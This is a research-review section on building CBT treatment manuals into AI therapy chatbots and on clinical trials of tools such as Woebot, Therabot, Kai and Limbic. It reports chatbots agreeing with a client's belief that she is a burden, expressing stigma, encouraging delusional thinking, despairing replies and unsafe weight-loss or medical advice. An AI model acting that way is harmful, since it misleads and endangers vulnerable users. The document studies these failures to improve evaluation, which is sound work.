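Adding CBT guidance to the prompt has barely improved the models researchers have tried it on, most of which were small or are now old. Building the manual into a model's training, or into software that runs the whole session, has raised competence scores more. But many of these results come from tests with simulated patients, and the most impressive comes from a company with a product to sell. Hardly any study has changed the manual while keeping the rest of the system the same.

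### From a book to a working system

There are at least seven ways to use a manual in an AI system. Here is what each might mean for the widower.

| Method | What the manual becomes | What happens when he mentions dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Questions and replies that people write in advance | He gets the next question on the "low activity" branch |
| Prompt | A page or so of instructions | The model has "ask before you advise" in front of it |
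| Retrieval | A collection of passages to search | Software adds a passage on lost routines to the prompt |
| Expert dialogues | Conversations that clinicians write for fine-tuning | The model replies much as the clinicians did to similar patients |
| Synthetic sessions | Conversations that another model writes for fine-tuning | The same, but a model wrote the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | A scoring sheet | The model asks the kind of question that scored well in practice |
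| Controller | A plan for the session | A second program decides it is too early for homework and has the model find out more |

According to *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review from the American Psychoanalytic Association, most of the therapy chatbots researchers have studied follow CBT scripts, including Woebot and Wysa. A scripted program can't say anything its writers didn't approve, but it is likely to miss warning signs they didn't anticipate, such as a man giving away his good saucepans.

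Developers often combine the other methods. In *coTherapist*, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) combine fine-tuning, retrieval and step-by-step planning in a small model meant to support clinicians. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* proposes that therapists help write the standing instructions, and that the software decide at each point whether to look anything up. Combining methods makes sense in a product, but it makes it hard to tell which part is responsible for the results.

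### Instructions in the prompt

Several groups, including Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, have tried to make a model follow CBT strategies by prompting it. Clinicians who evaluated such models have often reported better replies, but mostly in short, controlled tests. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) point out in *Therapy as an NLP Task* that models seem to write a single empathetic response better than human counsellors do, but few researchers have studied how models behave over a whole session.

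*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study of people trying to write prompts that worked for whole counselling sessions. Seven peer counsellors with CBT training wrote prompts for a range of models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3. They tested the prompts by playing the client in 110 sessions, and met every week to discuss what had gone wrong. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. Together, the counsellors and psychologists identified 15 kinds of ethical violation that persisted across models and prompts.

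Some of these look like the work of someone following a manual too literally. One chatbot kept classifying completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, one of CBT's standard thinking errors. A psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". In another session, a client from the Global South was sad that breaking their family's rules had hurt their mother so much. The chatbot answered that nobody else's actions can define your worth. That is a reasonable thing to say in CBT, but it had little to do with the mother. Kendall described good practice as "flexibility within fidelity", but these chatbots followed CBT without adapting it to the client.

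Other violations went against the manual. One client believed that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. A CBT therapist would help her examine these beliefs, but the chatbot sympathised with her as if they were true. Many replies were also so long that one psychologist compared the sessions to lectures. With these prompts, the models seem to have used CBT's vocabulary more reliably than they followed its method.

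The study did not compare the same models with and without a CBT prompt, so the prompts may still have helped. It also describes kinds of violation, not how often they happened. In the 27 simulated sessions, the client's lines came from a real conversation with a human counsellor and didn't change in response to the chatbot, which could make any chatbot seem inattentive. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

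Moore and colleagues (2025), whose work Bedi and colleagues cite, built their prompt from clinical guidelines. The models still expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Bedi and colleagues think the most likely cause is training that makes models agreeable. If so, a prompt would only partly help, because a few lines of instruction would have to counteract a tendency that developers trained into the model with a very large number of examples.

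### Looking up guidance before each reply

Bedi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they ran the same models with and without guidance. They had five models write the therapist's next line at each point in the 17 role-played sessions described earlier. The models worked either from the conversation alone or with added guidance, for which software searched 26 short tutorials where therapists explain CBT and put the three most relevant passages in the prompt. GPT-4o then scored the lines from 0 to 6 on each of six skills from the CTRS, the rating scale for CBT sessions.

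| Who wrote the replies | Understanding, no guidance | Understanding, with guidance | Average of six skills, no guidance | Average of six skills, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.29 | 3.18 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.53 | 2.47 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.59 | 2.00 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.35 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Therapists | 3.88 | – | 3.6 | – |

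Scores for understanding fell in all five models, and by more than a point in Qwen. Only GPT-4o-mini's average score rose, mostly because it did better at collaborating with the client and focusing on important thoughts and behaviours. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models already know enough about CBT and gain little from more information about it. That fits earlier research they cite, in which models answered questions about CBT well but were mostly worse than experts at writing therapeutic replies.

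But the experiment doesn't show that a manual makes models worse. The tutorials averaged 127 words and totaled about 3,300, while the VA manual has more than 150 pages and many annotated dialogues. More importantly, in the algorithm Bedi and colleagues describe, the models with guidance received only the last three turns of the conversation, while the models without it received the whole session, which averaged 39 turns. A model without access to what a client said 20 turns ago will understand him less well, however good its guidance is. A fair test would have given both versions the same amount of conversation.

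The guidance may also have led the models to treat an example in a tutorial as a fact about the client. In one exchange, a client says they ate nothing one day because they were worried about a test. With guidance, Mistral's response included a question about what might make it difficult to talk to the client's father that week, and Qwen's included a reference to a possible conflict with the family over the holidays. Neither the father nor the holidays come up in the exchange that Bedi and colleagues print.

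Guidance also made every model ask at least slightly more questions about the client's feelings, although three of the five already asked far more than the therapists did. The therapists were better at telling a client what they understood the client to be feeling. They averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, and no model scored above 0.02. Bedi and colleagues scored everything automatically and tested only fairly small models. A stronger model might make better use of a real manual.

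### Three sets of training data for Therabot

The Dartmouth College team behind Therabot put its effort into training. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who started the project with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz in 2019, describes two early failures in the *What's Your Problem?* podcast episode "Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?" (2025).

The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. This was reasonable, since research on cancer survivors, for example, suggests that such groups can improve people's mental health. But when the team typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it was depressed too, could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. It had learned to predict what comes next on a forum, where one despairing post often follows another, so it replied as a fellow sufferer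 instead of helping.

Next, the team trained a model on transcripts of thousands of videos used to teach therapists. When a user said they were depressed, it answered "mm hmm", and within about five turns it would often trace the user's problems to their parents. Murmuring "mm hmm" can work well in person, but it is useless in a chat window. *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, Jacobson's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, concludes that the model had picked up therapists' bad habits. Clinicians judged fewer than 15% of its replies appropriate.

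The team then wrote its own data. Members went chapter by chapter through treatment manuals that had done well in randomised trials, choosing techniques that would work in a chat. For each technique, they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote both sides of the conversation, including the best reply they could think of at every turn. A colleague reviewed each dialogue before the model trained on it. About 100 people have spent more than 100,000 hours in total on the project. The share of appropriate replies rose to over 85% some months before ChatGPT came out.

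The team then spent two years trying to provoke harmful replies, and wrote new dialogues for each weakness they found. One weakness was that the model would help almost anyone lose weight, even someone already dangerously thin. They didn't find every weakness. In the later clinical trial, when some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease, Therabot gave them medical advice instead of sending them to a doctor.

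Therabot is the best example of manuals making a model more useful, but its writers added a lot that the manuals didn't contain. A manual might explain how to plan rewarding activities. The writers still had to imagine a particular patient, decide how he would dodge the question, and know what a good therapist would say next. So the model learned from clinicians' understanding of people as well as from the manuals.

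The figures also come from the team's own clinicians, who rated replies in simulated conversations. The available models improved a great deal over those years, too. Better data probably explains most of the jump from 15% to 85%, but may not explain all of it.

If Therabot had learned only from these dialogues, that would matter for this report's main question. According to Valley News (2026), Heinz said the team trained its own model from scratch. But Jacobson's slides describe the work as expert fine-tuning, which normally starts from a model already trained on a lot of ordinary text. It seems unlikely that Therabot learned English, and everything it can say about divorce and unemployment, from CBT dialogues alone.

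Slingshot AI trained Ash on far more transcripts than Jacobson used, but also fine-tuned it on clinicians' annotations, so Jacobson's experience with transcripts doesn't necessarily apply to Ash. Real sessions may be good material for learning how clients talk, as long as the model learns how to reply from something else.

### Sessions that a model writes

Few developers can pay for 100,000 hours of work, so many have language models write the practice sessions. For *Steering the Compass*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced 9,688 CBT sessions this way. They started from 23 real sessions by trained peer counsellors and a collection of negative thoughts, each paired with several more helpful ones. For each session, GPT-4o picked one of the helpful thoughts and invented the client's circumstances. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote both sides of the conversation and labelled each of the counsellor's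 replies with one of eight strategies, such as listening or reframing a thought.

GPT-4o gave the sessions an average of about 5.8 out of 6 on the same six CTRS skills that Bedi and colleagues used, and two postgraduate psychology students broadly agreed. GPT-4o gave the licensed professionals in Bedi and colleagues' recordings an average of only 3.6. I would not infer from this that Gemini is a far better therapist than those professionals.

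A more likely explanation is that the clients are easy to counsel. GPT-4o chose the client's new way of thinking before the session began, and the same model, playing the counsellor, then led the client to it.

Real sessions rarely go so smoothly. The widower might brighten as he describes his daughter's stew, turn angry when the therapist asks about Tuesday, and go home sadder than he came. He might say "I suppose so" to every suggestion and do none of them. Or the therapist might call cooking for one "a small thing" and offend him, because his wife had cooked for them both for 40 years. Therapists call such a break in the alliance a rupture, and repairing ruptures is an important part of their job. A model trained only on agreeable clients will have few examples of either to learn from.

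Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, tried to make simulated patients harder to please. They gave each one a resistance score r between 0 (fully cooperative) and 1 (highly resistant), and updated it after every reply:

r(next) = r + Δ − 0.15 × (r − r(base))

Here Δ is the patient model's judgement of how the therapist's last remark affected it. It can't go below −0.10 or above +0.15, because people tend to react more strongly to bad experiences than to good ones. The last term pulls patients back towards their usual attitude, r(base).

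Suppose the widower is a resistant patient with a baseline of 0.83, and his score is now 0.70. The therapist asks a good question, so Δ is −0.10. His score falls to 0.70 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.62, which is low enough to count as neutral. Then the therapist makes the clumsy remark about the small thing, and Δ is +0.15. His score rises to 0.62 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.80, which is higher than it was before the good question.

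The simulated therapist scored about 6 out of 6 for consistency of strategy with cooperative patients but only about 2 with resistant ones, even though it used the same model in both cases. A high CTRS score with an agreeable simulated client is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues also saved the therapist's reasoning before each reply, such as which belief it suspected and why. These records resemble the bracketed notes in the VA manual's sample dialogues. Models fine-tuned on the new sessions scored 26% higher with cooperative patients, and 17% higher with resistant ones, than models trained on earlier text-only collections. The dataset has only 150 sessions, so the quality of the examples seems to matter more than the quantity. But the patients were simulated, and a formula for resistance leaves out most of the reasons someone might resist.

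### Practising for a score

Reinforcement learning uses the manual's standards without anyone writing example answers. In TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, hold five-turn CBT sessions with simulated patients. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored every session on the CTRS and checked for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily life.

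The reward was the sum of the skill scores, each divided by 6, minus a penalty for every safety failure. If the skills have equal weight, a session that scores 3 on each of nine skills gets a reward of 4.5 before penalties. The model held four sessions with each patient. If the rewards for those sessions were 5, 4, 4 and 3, the training made replies like those in the first session more likely and replies like those in the last less likely. Every reply in a session got the same credit, so a bad question in a good session counted as good. Zhu and colleagues' method, described earlier, was more precise because it credited each reply separately.

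Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating gave the original model an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained model 0.60, just below the 0.61 that corresponds to the CTRS competence threshold of 40 points. The score for understanding rose from 0.17 to 0.68, but the score for homework reached only 0.27. When a patient said that her body recoiled whenever she tried to discuss her fears, the original model explained how the brain reacts to past pain. The trained model asked what thought went through her mind at that moment, which is what the manual recommends.

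These results don't cover guided discovery or the use of CBT techniques, which Huang and colleagues left out of the reward because their human experts agreed too little about them. This was sensible, since a model can't learn much from a score that mostly reflects who gave it. But it is hard to see how a developer could use reinforcement learning to teach a skill that experts can't score consistently.

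The safety results also show that therapeutic skill and safety are different things. With the penalties, the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20 by the clinicians' count. Without them, CBT training didn't make the model any better at noticing a crisis, and its failure rate was 0.43 by the automatic judge's count, slightly higher than the untrained model's 0.38.

Larger models did as well without this training. The automatic judge gave o3-mini 0.65 and Llama 4 Scout 0.61 with only a prompt, compared with 0.59 for the trained Qwen. So the poor results of prompting in older studies may partly reflect weak models. All these scores come from patients who were probably too easy to read. In a check of 40 conversations, five exchanges were always enough to identify the right patient profile among ten candidates, which few therapists could do with real clients.

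### Controlling the whole session

A prompt stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas a controller is a separate program or model that follows the session and updates the therapist model's instructions as it goes. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly simple controller with 65 university students who had mild or moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism. Each student had a single 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and moved the chatbot from getting acquainted to working out the problem, then to a technique, and finally to a polite ending.

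*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across earlier studies. The standardised difference was 0.30, so if both sets of scores follow similar bell curves, a chatbot session would score higher than a human one about 42% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared when Herbener and colleagues used only the six best studies of human therapists.

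The chatbot did better than the human average on general skills such as warmth and understanding, but worse on skills specific to CBT: identifying the beliefs that mattered, leading clients to their own discoveries and adapting techniques to the individual. Understanding is easy to express in a text conversation. Choosing a technique that suits a particular student is harder because it requires an accurate idea of what keeps that student's problem going, and the controller could only signal that it was time for a technique.

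Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no connection to Therabot, praises it in Valley News for being built on CBT, but says good therapy starts with working out who the patient is, before any technique. He doubts a chatbot can do this, because it has only the patient's words.

The comparison with human therapists is rough. Graduate students rated the chatbot from transcripts and knew it was an AI, while the human scores came from other studies with different clients and raters. Herbener also warned that "good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness".

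The strongest result for controllers comes from Limbic, a company whose assistant British health services use. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested the company's "Limbic Layer", which does clinical reasoning for a general model. The researchers randomly assigned 227 participants to a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, with a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or with one of the same models plus the layer. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had written them.

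Models with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than plain models, and higher than the therapists. The improvement was about the same for all four models. Clinicians preferred the version with the layer 83% of the time on criteria such as structure, clinical rationale and avoiding harm. Limbic also says that 74% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top tenth of human sessions.

This test was better than most because the participants were real people who could say whatever they liked, the raters were blinded, and the same models were tested with and without the layer. It is fairly convincing evidence that software around a model can make its sessions look much more like good CBT.

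It is less convincing as a comparison with human therapists. The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* notes that the treatment was text-based, so the therapists had to type and couldn't hear a flat voice or use silence. The experts favored the AI, but the participants rated it and the human therapists about equally.

Limbic also has a large stake in the result. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* says that the company's researchers led the study, and the company's backers include the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, called the findings promising but not proven. Outside researchers would need to repeat the study, ideally giving the plain models the best possible CBT prompt, because a weak prompt would make the layer look better than it is.

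Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Among the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the layer is most active during structured sessions, so people who complete more of them get more exposure. These people may also be more motivated, and more likely to recover anyway. An earlier randomised trial, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), found that people used Limbic's app for 3.8 times as long as others used digital CBT workbooks, but that the app was no more effective over six weeks.

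### Why control might work better than text

The results across these studies favour using a controller to run the session over relying on a prompt, though the comparison is indirect. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues note that language models often struggle to stick to clinical guidelines over long conversations, which would explain why a prompted model can write an excellent single reply and still run a poor session. A model prompted to review homework has to retrieve, 30 turns later, the widower's agreement to make soup on two evenings, and detect that nobody has asked him about it. A controller can store the task in a list and bring it up at the right moment.

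Wang and colleagues' experiments with StratCBT, their collection of synthetic sessions, provide some direct evidence that models reply better when they first choose a strategy. Every model tested wrote replies closer to those in the synthetic sessions when it had to select one of the eight strategies before each reply. Asking models to criticise and revise their own replies helped less. But closeness to a synthetic reply is a weak measure of quality, for the reasons given above.

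Controlling the course of a session isn't enough without an understanding of the patient. Herbener and colleagues' controller tracked the time, but the chatbot still often missed the belief that mattered. Limbic's layer apparently does better because it reasons about the patient as well as the schedule. If so, the advantage may come less from the manual than from an extra step in which a model works out what is wrong before it replies. Therapists do this when they write a case formulation, one of the parts of CBT that manuals explain least fully.

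An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving several groups of real clients different versions of one strong model. The first version would have the full manual in its prompt. The second would have a controller that manages only time and phases, and the third would have a controller that also keeps a written case formulation and updates it after every reply. The fourth would keep the same kind of formulation but have no CBT text. If the fourth did about as well as the third, the model had probably already learned enough CBT in pretraining and had lacked a routine for reasoning about the client.

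## Do people get better after using AI therapy tools?

People who use AI therapy tools usually report fewer symptoms a few weeks later, and in most trials they improve more than people who get nothing. The advantage often shrinks when the comparison group also gets something useful to do.

Most of these trials rely on two short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 measures depression from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21. Researchers often treat a score of 10 on either as the point where symptoms become moderate.

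### Chatbots that follow a script

Woebot, which came out in 2017, taught CBT through short daily chats that its writers had scripted in advance as a decision tree. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested it on 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. For two weeks, 34 of them used Woebot, and the other 36 got a link to a government e-book about depression in students. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 depression scale and the e-book group 13.7, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety was about the same in both groups.

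The trial was small and short, and everyone knew which group they were in. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. Dropout was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores.

Woebot expressed empathy with almost no understanding behind it. When a user chose "lonely" from its list of moods, it replied that it was sorry and that everyone feels a little lonely sometimes. If the widower had chosen a cheerful mood, it might have answered "Yay, always good to hear that!" Because its replies were warm, the trial doesn't show what CBT techniques can do without warmth. The students' comments suggested that how Woebot treated them affected their opinion of it more than what it taught.

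The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes another trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led CBT group did.

Several reviews have since pooled chatbot trials. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers CBT chatbots of every kind. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes simple decision trees but isn't limited to CBT. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers AI-based CBT chatbots. The table gives the chatbots' advantage over comparison groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

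| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | – |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.55 means that about 71% of chatbot users end up less depressed than the typical person in a comparison group. At follow-up, Gong and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.32, or about 63%, and no significant benefit for anxiety. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low because many trials had a high risk of bias and results varied widely. They estimated that the true effect on depression in a new setting could range from a very large benefit to slight harm.

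Woebot no longer exists, but the reasons given for its closure have little to do with whether its users got better. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) announced that the company would retire it on 30 June 2025, four years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave breakthrough status to a related product for postnatal depression. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The FDA also hadn't told developers how to test products based on language models, which made it risky to modernise the app. The company had already tried generative AI in a randomised trial, and Campellone (2025) found that the technology could keep the user experience and the relationship intact, given the right safeguards. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative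 AI in Mental Health* adds that the market had come to prefer more adaptive systems.

### Therabot's trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) was the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through online adverts. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, immediately and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. In the Therabot group, 95% used the app, for an average of about six hours in the first four weeks. Only seven people withdrew from the study.

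Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot users with their own starting point, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* also gives figures for the waiting list. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2, so people on the waiting list had improved just over half as much as people with the chatbot.

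The remaining advantage over waiting, about 3.5 points, is still substantial, but it is smaller than the five-point fall that usually counts as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than five points. After four weeks, anxiety and weight concerns had improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more with Therabot than with waiting, which is a large effect. The advantage for anxiety persisted at eight weeks, while the advantage for weight concerns fell to 0.63 standard deviations.

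The Mental Elf also points out that about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. Randomisation should have spread them fairly evenly between the groups, so this probably doesn't explain the result. But it means some people used Therabot in addition to medicine or therapy.

Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, which costs more than a chatbot alone.

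The Therabot trial had no group with a human therapist. Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help* says that therapy bots are as effective as human therapists, but that claim rests on comparing Therabot's results with those of other trials, whose patients may have been quite different. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

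### What a waiting list can and can't rule out

The study of Slingshot AI's app Ash shows why a trial needs a comparison group. Hull and colleagues followed 305 users for ten weeks and found that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, but everyone in the study used Ash. To be included, users had to score at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires, and people often download such an app during a bad month. Some would have scored lower later even without the app, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Users also had to complete at least one later questionnaire, and those who had given up on the app had less reason to do so.

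A waiting-list control group accounts for regression to the mean and natural recovery, since both also affect the people who wait. But it can't show which part of a treatment helped, because the treated group gets the techniques, the sympathy, a daily reminder and the hope of starting something new all at once. People who know that help is coming in eight weeks may also put off seeing a doctor or joining a lunch club, which would make the treatment look better than it is. And when people know which group they are in, those with the chatbot may rate themselves slightly better because they expect to feel better or want to please the researchers.

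The largest trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students assigned to Kai scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale, than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. Their depression scores were also 2 points lower than those of students on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in all three groups.

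ConsultantLive reports that among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 58% no longer had them after using Kai, compared with 14% after group therapy and 10% on the waiting list. Such percentages can make a modest average difference look large, because a student who drops from just above the cut-off to just below it counts as recovered. About 61% of Kai's users were still active in the twelfth week. According to ReachMD, Kai's advantage over the waiting list was still about 2 points for both anxiety and depression three months after treatment, a longer follow-up than in most chatbot trials.

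If Kai's advantage over group therapy was the same as its advantage over waiting, group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. Perhaps the groups weren't very good, or weren't aimed at anxiety, or students skipped them. In that case, the result is weak evidence that Kai would do better than human therapy that works. According to ConsultantLive, Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the platform. Kai also has a human support team that is on call day and night and gets an alert when the system detects acute distress (EurekAlert!, 2026).

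### Tougher comparisons

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, assigned 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression to Limbic's app or to CBT workbooks in PDF form. People given the app used it for much longer than the others used the workbooks, but they improved no more over six weeks. Both groups had CBT exercises and reason to hope they would work, so the main difference was that the app adapted its material and talked to its users. Limbic's own researchers ran the trial, so any bias would probably have favored the app. Six weeks may have been too short for the extra use to make a difference. A good workbook may also provide most of what a person with mild symptoms can get from CBT without a therapist, as the research on unguided courses suggested.

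Another trial, reported by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that uses solution-focused therapy. This therapy helps the client find a small step that would improve things, rather than analysing the problem at length. Over three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have nine structured sessions with ChatMind, 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

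Both chatbots reduced scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, compared with no treatment, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. They did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. Neither did significantly better than no treatment on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire, so even the depression result is uncertain.

This result weakens the case for specialised therapy apps, but it doesn't prove that the therapeutic method is useless. The groups were too small for the trial to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the chatbots, which is nearly the whole benefit of using a chatbot at all. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT's training data also included a great deal about therapy, and the researchers asked people to talk to it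 as if it were a therapist, so many of them may have received some therapeutic technique without any manual in the prompt.

The research on empathy labels described earlier showed that people value a reply less when they think an AI wrote it. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers in Guangzhou assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. To keep this belief the same in both treated groups, they told everyone in them that their therapist was an AI. The counsellors were psychology and psychiatry undergraduates with three months of training. Treatment was eight hours of typed conversation over four weeks.

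GAD-7 scores fell by 3.6 points with the counsellors and 1.9 with the chatbot. Neither group did significantly better than the people who got nothing. The counsellors' clients did do significantly better when the researchers left out the three people who had dropped out, but that result is fragile because it depends on excluding three people. With groups of 30, the researchers could reliably detect only a large benefit, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

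The participants' own accounts are more informative. The counsellors' clients rated the benefit of treatment at 64 out of 75, and the chatbot group rated it at 54, although both groups thought they had been talking to a machine. The chatbot group described the chatbot as formulaic and said it missed emotional nuances. Their anxiety fell in the first two weeks and then levelled off, while the counsellors' clients kept improving.

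The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and a current one would probably do better. One referee, Cordos, noted in the journal's published *Review Reports* that neither the chatbot nor the counsellors followed a session-by-session plan, which makes the treatment hard to reproduce. An anonymous referee objected that the counsellors had practised sounding like an AI, which may have suppressed the empathy and flexibility that a human can offer. The researchers call the results exploratory because they selected these 90 people from a larger project by criteria that weren't part of its original plan.

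### Which ingredient helped?

These trials compare whole products. Kuta and colleagues came closest to comparing a therapeutic method with none, but they didn't check whether the two chatbots were equally warm. In Guangzhou, the counsellors and the chatbot used the same CBT guidelines but differed in understanding, speed, style and probably skill. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth alone for a month and found no effect on emotional health, but their chatbots weren't delivering therapy and most of their users were well.

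Huang, Li and colleagues looked for links between chatbots' features and treatment outcomes across their 11 trials. Two raters scored each chatbot from 1 to 5 on six features, including emotional responsiveness, meaning how well it adapted its empathetic replies to the user. People were more likely to complete treatment with chatbots that were more responsive, gave structured feedback or talked to them often. The links with symptoms were much less consistent. Eleven trials are too few for firm conclusions about six features, especially as the raters had to rely on published descriptions of the chatbots.

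Shoshani and colleagues found that students who rated their alliance with Kai more highly used it more and improved more. The ratings covered Kai's warmth, empathy and professionalism. Students who were already feeling better may have given higher ratings, as can also happen with human therapists.

Expressed empathy therefore seems to keep people using a therapy tool, but it is less clear whether it relieves their symptoms. If empathy helps only by keeping people in treatment, it is useful only if the additional sessions help, and in Limbic's trial the extra use didn't help.

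### A two-by-two trial

A trial could separate the manual from the warmth by giving four groups different versions of the same strong model. Two versions would follow a CBT manual and two would not, and one of each pair would express a lot of empathy while the other expressed little. After the widower mentions his evenings, the four might reply like this:

| | High expressed empathy | Low expressed empathy |
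|---|---|---|
| Manual | "Six o'clock sounds like the hardest part of the day. Would you try making soup on two evenings, and we'll see if it helps?" | "Make soup on two evenings this week. Rate your mood from 0 to 10 before and after." |
| No manual | "Six o'clock sounds like the hardest part of the day. What were dinners like when she was there?" | "You mentioned six o'clock. What usually happens then?" |

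The researchers would have to tell the versions without a manual to avoid planned activities and thought records, and to explore the user's concerns instead. Otherwise the model would still suggest CBT exercises that it knows from pretraining, even with no manual in the prompt. The versions with low empathy should be polite and accurate, not cold. All four versions should remember earlier conversations, send the same number of reminders, write replies of similar length, say that they are AI and respond to suicide risk in the same way.

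Raters who don't know which version they are reading should then check samples of the conversations. The versions with a manual should score higher on the CBT items of the CTRS, and the warm versions higher for empathy. If following the manual made the model sound colder, the researchers would need to correct this before the trial began. The researchers should also ask users how well understood they felt.

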